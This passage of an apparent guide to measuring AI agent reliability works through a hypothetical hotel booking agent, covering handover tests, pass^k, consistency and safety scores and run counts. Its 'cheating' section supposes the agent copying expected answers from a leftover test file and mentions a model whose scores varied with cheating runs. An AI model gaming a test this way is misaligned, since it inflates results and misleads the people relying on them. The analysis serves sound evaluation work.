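Fifty tasks still fail. To find the cause, the developer reruns all 200 tasks, changing one thing at a time. In a *handover test*, the agent receives the first k actions of the reference solution and their results, then completes the task itself.

| Change to the test | Tasks completed out of 200 |
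|---|---|
| None | 150 |
| Hand over after 3 reference actions | 151 |
| Hand over after 4 reference actions | 188 |
| Hand over after 7 reference actions | 192 |
| Show the current booking record before every action | 153 |
| Insert a harmless extra look-up after step two | 149 |
| Insert a look-up of the wrong guest's booking after step two | 131 |

Supplying the fourth action adds 37 completed tasks, while supplying the next three adds only four more. Each supplied action shortens the agent's remaining task, which could raise success by itself, as in the planning experiments that supplied 15 correct actions. Since the next three actions also shorten the task but add few completions, the shorter length explains little of the jump, and the agent usually fails because it chooses the wrong rate.

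A handover can't measure exposure bias, because the history it supplies contains no mistakes. To measure it, the developer inserts an error, as in the running-sum experiments, and compares the result with a harmless insertion of the same length. Looking up the wrong guest changes nothing in the database, so the agent can still complete the task, but it completes 18 fewer of the 200 tasks (9%) than after the harmless look-up. If the agent looks up the wrong guest in 1% of tasks, the lasting effect of those mistakes makes it fail roughly an additional 0.09% of all tasks. The inserted error should come from the agent's own failed runs if possible, since artificial mistakes can be easier to spot than natural ones.

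Showing the true booking record before every action would help an agent that loses track of what it has done. Here the agent completes only three more tasks with the record. The developer should also count how many tasks succeeded only with the record and how many only without it. If the counts are five and two, chance could easily explain the difference. Together the results suggest training the agent better on the hotel's rates, and a longer memory or a program that tracks bookings would probably help much less.

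### Test a cheaper score against outcomes

Full rollouts may be too slow to repeat for every new version of the agent. The developer can use a faster measure instead, but first has to check that it ranks versions in the same order as task success does.

| Version | Accuracy on all steps | Accuracy at step four | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96.0% | 75% | 75% |
| B | 96.3% | 68% | 69% |
| C | 95.1% | 81% | 80% |
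| D | 96.5% | 71% | 70% |
| E | 94.6% | 78% | 79% |

Accuracy on all steps ranks the versions almost backwards, with a rank correlation of −0.8, while accuracy at step four ranks them perfectly. But a score unrelated to success has a 1 in 120 chance of ranking five versions correctly, and a developer who tried 20 unrelated scores would have about a 15% chance of finding at least one that does. The developer should test the chosen score on new versions before relying on it.

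The model versions should also be similar to those the developer will compare later. In driving, open-loop error predicted performance better within one design than across designs. On the robot arm, the number of demonstrations predicted success about as well as action error did, so any new score needs to predict success better than an equally simple measure. A simulator is a cheaper substitute for real trials and needs the same check.

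### Run each task many times

One run per task does not show whether the agent would succeed on the same task again. The developer now runs each task 20 times from the same starting state. To bring conditions closer to real use, the agent samples its actions and a language model plays the guest. The runs are independent only if nothing carries over from one to the next.

The agent succeeds in 3,000 of the 4,000 runs, an average of 75%. It completes 110 tasks in all 20 runs, 40 tasks in 16 runs, 20 tasks in 8 runs, and 30 tasks in none. A rival agent also averages 75%, but it completes each task in 15 of its 20 runs.

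Yao and colleagues introduced *pass^k* to distinguish agents like these. It is the probability that all of k independent attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. For a task with c successes in n runs, their estimate is

C(c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If a task succeeds in 16 of 20 runs, 4,368 of the 15,504 possible groups of five contain no failure, so the estimate at k = 5 is 28.2%. The final figure is the average of these estimates over all tasks.

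| Agent | Average success | All five attempts succeed (pass^5) | At least one of five succeeds (pass@5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel agent | 75% | 60.7% | 84.5% |
| Rival | 75% | 19.4% | 99.99% |

The last column uses the older measure *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming problems for which tests can pick out a correct answer from several attempts. The rival would be the better choice if a reliable check could catch its failures and the hotel could safely try again. But a failed attempt may already have cancelled a room, and guests who make the same request on different days each get one attempt. Another advantage of the hotel agent is that staff could take over the kinds of booking it always gets wrong. The developer should first check, though, that the expected answers are right for the 30 tasks the agent never completes. Yao and colleagues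 ran each of their shop tasks more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examined those with few or no successes.

Their results show that failures can be much more common on some tasks than on others. GPT-4o, which is now outdated, succeeded in about 61% of runs on the shop tasks, and its pass^8 was just under 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 1.9%.

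### When consistency changes the ranking

Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times per model. The researchers come from Microsoft and four American universities, and Microsoft hosts most of the tested models on its cloud service. The table shows how many tasks each model completed in every run, in only some runs, or in none. It covers the six models with the highest average success among those not trained for this test.

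| Model | Average success | All 20 runs | Some runs | No runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 102 | 347 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth on average success but second on the number of tasks it completed on every attempt. That number is 103 higher than GPT-5.4's, but Astra also failed 147 tasks on every attempt, over three times as many as GPT-5.4. Astra's exact rank on average success is uncertain because the margins of error of the lower four models overlap, but the difference in consistent successes is much larger.

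With 20 runs, the estimate of pass^20 is the share of tasks that succeed in every run, which is 45.6% for Astra and 25.2% for GPT-5.4. Li and colleagues report somewhat higher figures for both because they use (c/n)^k, which gives a task with 19 successes in 20 runs a score of 0.36 instead of zero. They chose this formula because it can distinguish between weak models that rarely succeed in every run. But it overstates pass^k on average, so figures from the two formulas should not appear in the same ranking.

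Some of the inconsistency may come from the test itself. The researchers count server errors as failures. GPT-5.4-mini plays the customer, so the customer's wording changes from run to run. In an audit, automated judges flagged 10.4% of the customer's later messages to GPT-5.4 for claims that the task did not support, compared with 1.7% of those to Claude Opus 5. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of a sample of these flags, and the audit did not include Astra. Even so, the simulated customer may have made the task harder for some models than for others.

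### Measure more than success

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures of reliability based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They group these measures under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

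Their measure of consistent outcomes is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The hotel agent scores 0.78 and its rival 0.25. An agent that failed every run would also score 1, so the score means little without the success rate. Other measures in the group compare the agent's actions across runs and track how much its time and costs vary.

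To measure robustness, the developer repeats the tasks with a change that should not affect the right answer and divides the new success rate by the old one. Rabanser and colleagues use three kinds of change:

- Faults in the tools, such as a booking system that times out.
- Changes to the environment, such as a new date format or a renamed field.
- New wording for the same request.

If the hotel agent's success falls from 75% to 60% when the system renames the "rate" field, its score is 0.80. The formula caps scores at 1, so an accidental improvement can't offset weaknesses elsewhere in the average.

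Predictability depends on how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. If the hotel agent reports 75% confidence for every task, its confidence matches its average success rate exactly but doesn't help staff decide which bookings to check. To reveal this problem, Rabanser and colleagues also measure how often the agent is more confident in a successful run than in a failed one.

Rabanser and colleagues' safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the results are. Each task with a violation gets a severity weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The share of tasks with violations is multiplied by their average weight, and the result is subtracted from 1. An agent that causes moderate harm (0.5) in 1% of tasks scores 0.995, the same as one that causes severe harm (1) in 0.5% of tasks. The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average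 over ordinary tasks could hide rare disasters. The hotel should likewise set a separate limit on severe errors, such as cancelling another guest's booking, so that good results elsewhere can't offset them.

### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose the developer retrains the agent on room rates, and the new version completes 300 new tasks without a failure. If the runs are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence limit on p of about 3/n, which is about 1% for 300 runs.

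| Claimed success rate | Runs needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

Each failure increases the number of runs the developer needs to support a claim of 99% reliability, to 473 with one failure and 628 with two. The developer has to fix the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the result looks good raises the chance of a false claim above 5%.

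The 300 runs also have to be on different tasks, drawn from the kinds of requests guests will make. Running 15 tasks 20 times each gives 300 runs, but those runs are weak evidence of reliability on other tasks. They don't even establish that each of the 15 is reliable, because 20 successes in a row on a task are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

In Li and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5 made 10,140 attempts. If these had been independent samples, the margin of error on its average would have been about 0.9 percentage points. The researchers instead resampled whole tasks, keeping all 20 runs of each task together, and got a margin of about 3.7 points. More runs on the same tasks would hardly reduce it, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the test.

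A similar problem arises if the hotel lets the original agent handle only the 110 tasks it always completed. The developer would have chosen those tasks for their good results, some of which may have been luck. The developer can claim that the agent is reliable on such tasks only if it also completes new tasks of the same kinds.

### How the risk of failure changes during a task

A developer may also want to predict success on tasks longer than those in the test. The simplest model assumes a constant risk of failure per minute of work, which gives success a *half-life*, h. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

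S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed this model for AI agents in 2025 and later revised it. It is the continuous form of the earlier p^H formula, with time in place of steps. The original hotel agent succeeds in 75% of tasks that take a clerk 12 minutes, which gives a half-life of about 29 minutes. The model predicts 56% success on 24-minute tasks and 24% on one-hour tasks. It predicts 99% success only on tasks of about 25 seconds or less, because the task length for 99% success is always about one sixty-ninth of the half-life.

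These predictions could be badly wrong for the hotel agent, since most of its failures come from one decision, the choice of rate. As with key tokens, the effect of longer tasks on reliability depends on whether they add more choices of rate or only more routine actions.

The measured failure rate can also fall from step to step even when the risk on each task is constant. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 20% risk of failure at every step and the other half carry none. At the first step, 10% of all runs fail. Only runs on the risky tasks drop out, so the failure rate among the remaining runs is 8.9% at the second step and 7.8% at the third. An agent whose risk fell from 10% to 8.9% to 7.8% on every task would produce the same figures.

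Running each task several times can separate these explanations, which a single run per task cannot do even if the developer records exactly when each failure happens. After ten steps, both agents have an average success rate of 55%. The first agent always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 11% of the time on the rest, so its pass^5 is about 50%. The second succeeds 55% of the time on every task, so its pass^5 is about 5%. The remedies also differ, because the first agent needs to improve on particular tasks and the second on the early steps of every task.

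### Decide what to do with cheating

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. In June 2026, METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol varied with how METR scored runs in which the model cheated.

Such a choice affects the hotel agent's result. Suppose that in 240 of its 3,000 successful runs, the agent found the expected booking in a file that the developer had left in the test system and copied it. The final database is correct, but the agent won't have such a file when it handles real guests' requests.

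| Treatment of the 240 runs | Success rate | Half-life under the constant-risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 75.0% | 29 minutes |
| Leave them out | 73.4% | 27 minutes |
| Count them as failures | 69.0% | 22 minutes |

Leaving out the runs in which the agent cheated gives an accurate result only if it would otherwise have done about as well on them as on the rest, and it may have cheated mainly on tasks it couldn't do. Counting them as failures is accurate only if it would have completed none of them honestly. The developer should publish all three results, remove the file and run those tasks again.

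### What tests before deployment leave out

Even 300 clean runs support a claim only about guests, tools and systems like those in the test. Li and colleagues left out tasks with more than one defensible outcome, and simulated customers who always cooperate, never misremember a detail and never change their minds. Rabanser and colleagues test ordinary variation and accidental faults but not deliberate attacks, such as a message written to trick the agent into revealing another guest's details.

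Suppose 30% of real guests change their request partway through, and the original hotel agent succeeds with only half of them. Its success rate would fall from 75% to 67.5%, even though the agent had not changed. The developer could not have predicted the 50% by reweighting the old results, because the old tests included no guests who changed their requests. Once the developer knows about these guests, new tests can include them in the right proportion.

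The hotel may also change its booking system, rates or rules, or the model's supplier may release an update. Robustness tests cover only the changes that the developer anticipated. After any such change, the developer needs new test runs, because the earlier ones used a system that is no longer in use. The first real bookings can supply some of the missing evidence if the hotel starts with a small number, has staff approve each of the model's changes before it takes effect, and records requests that the tests did not include.
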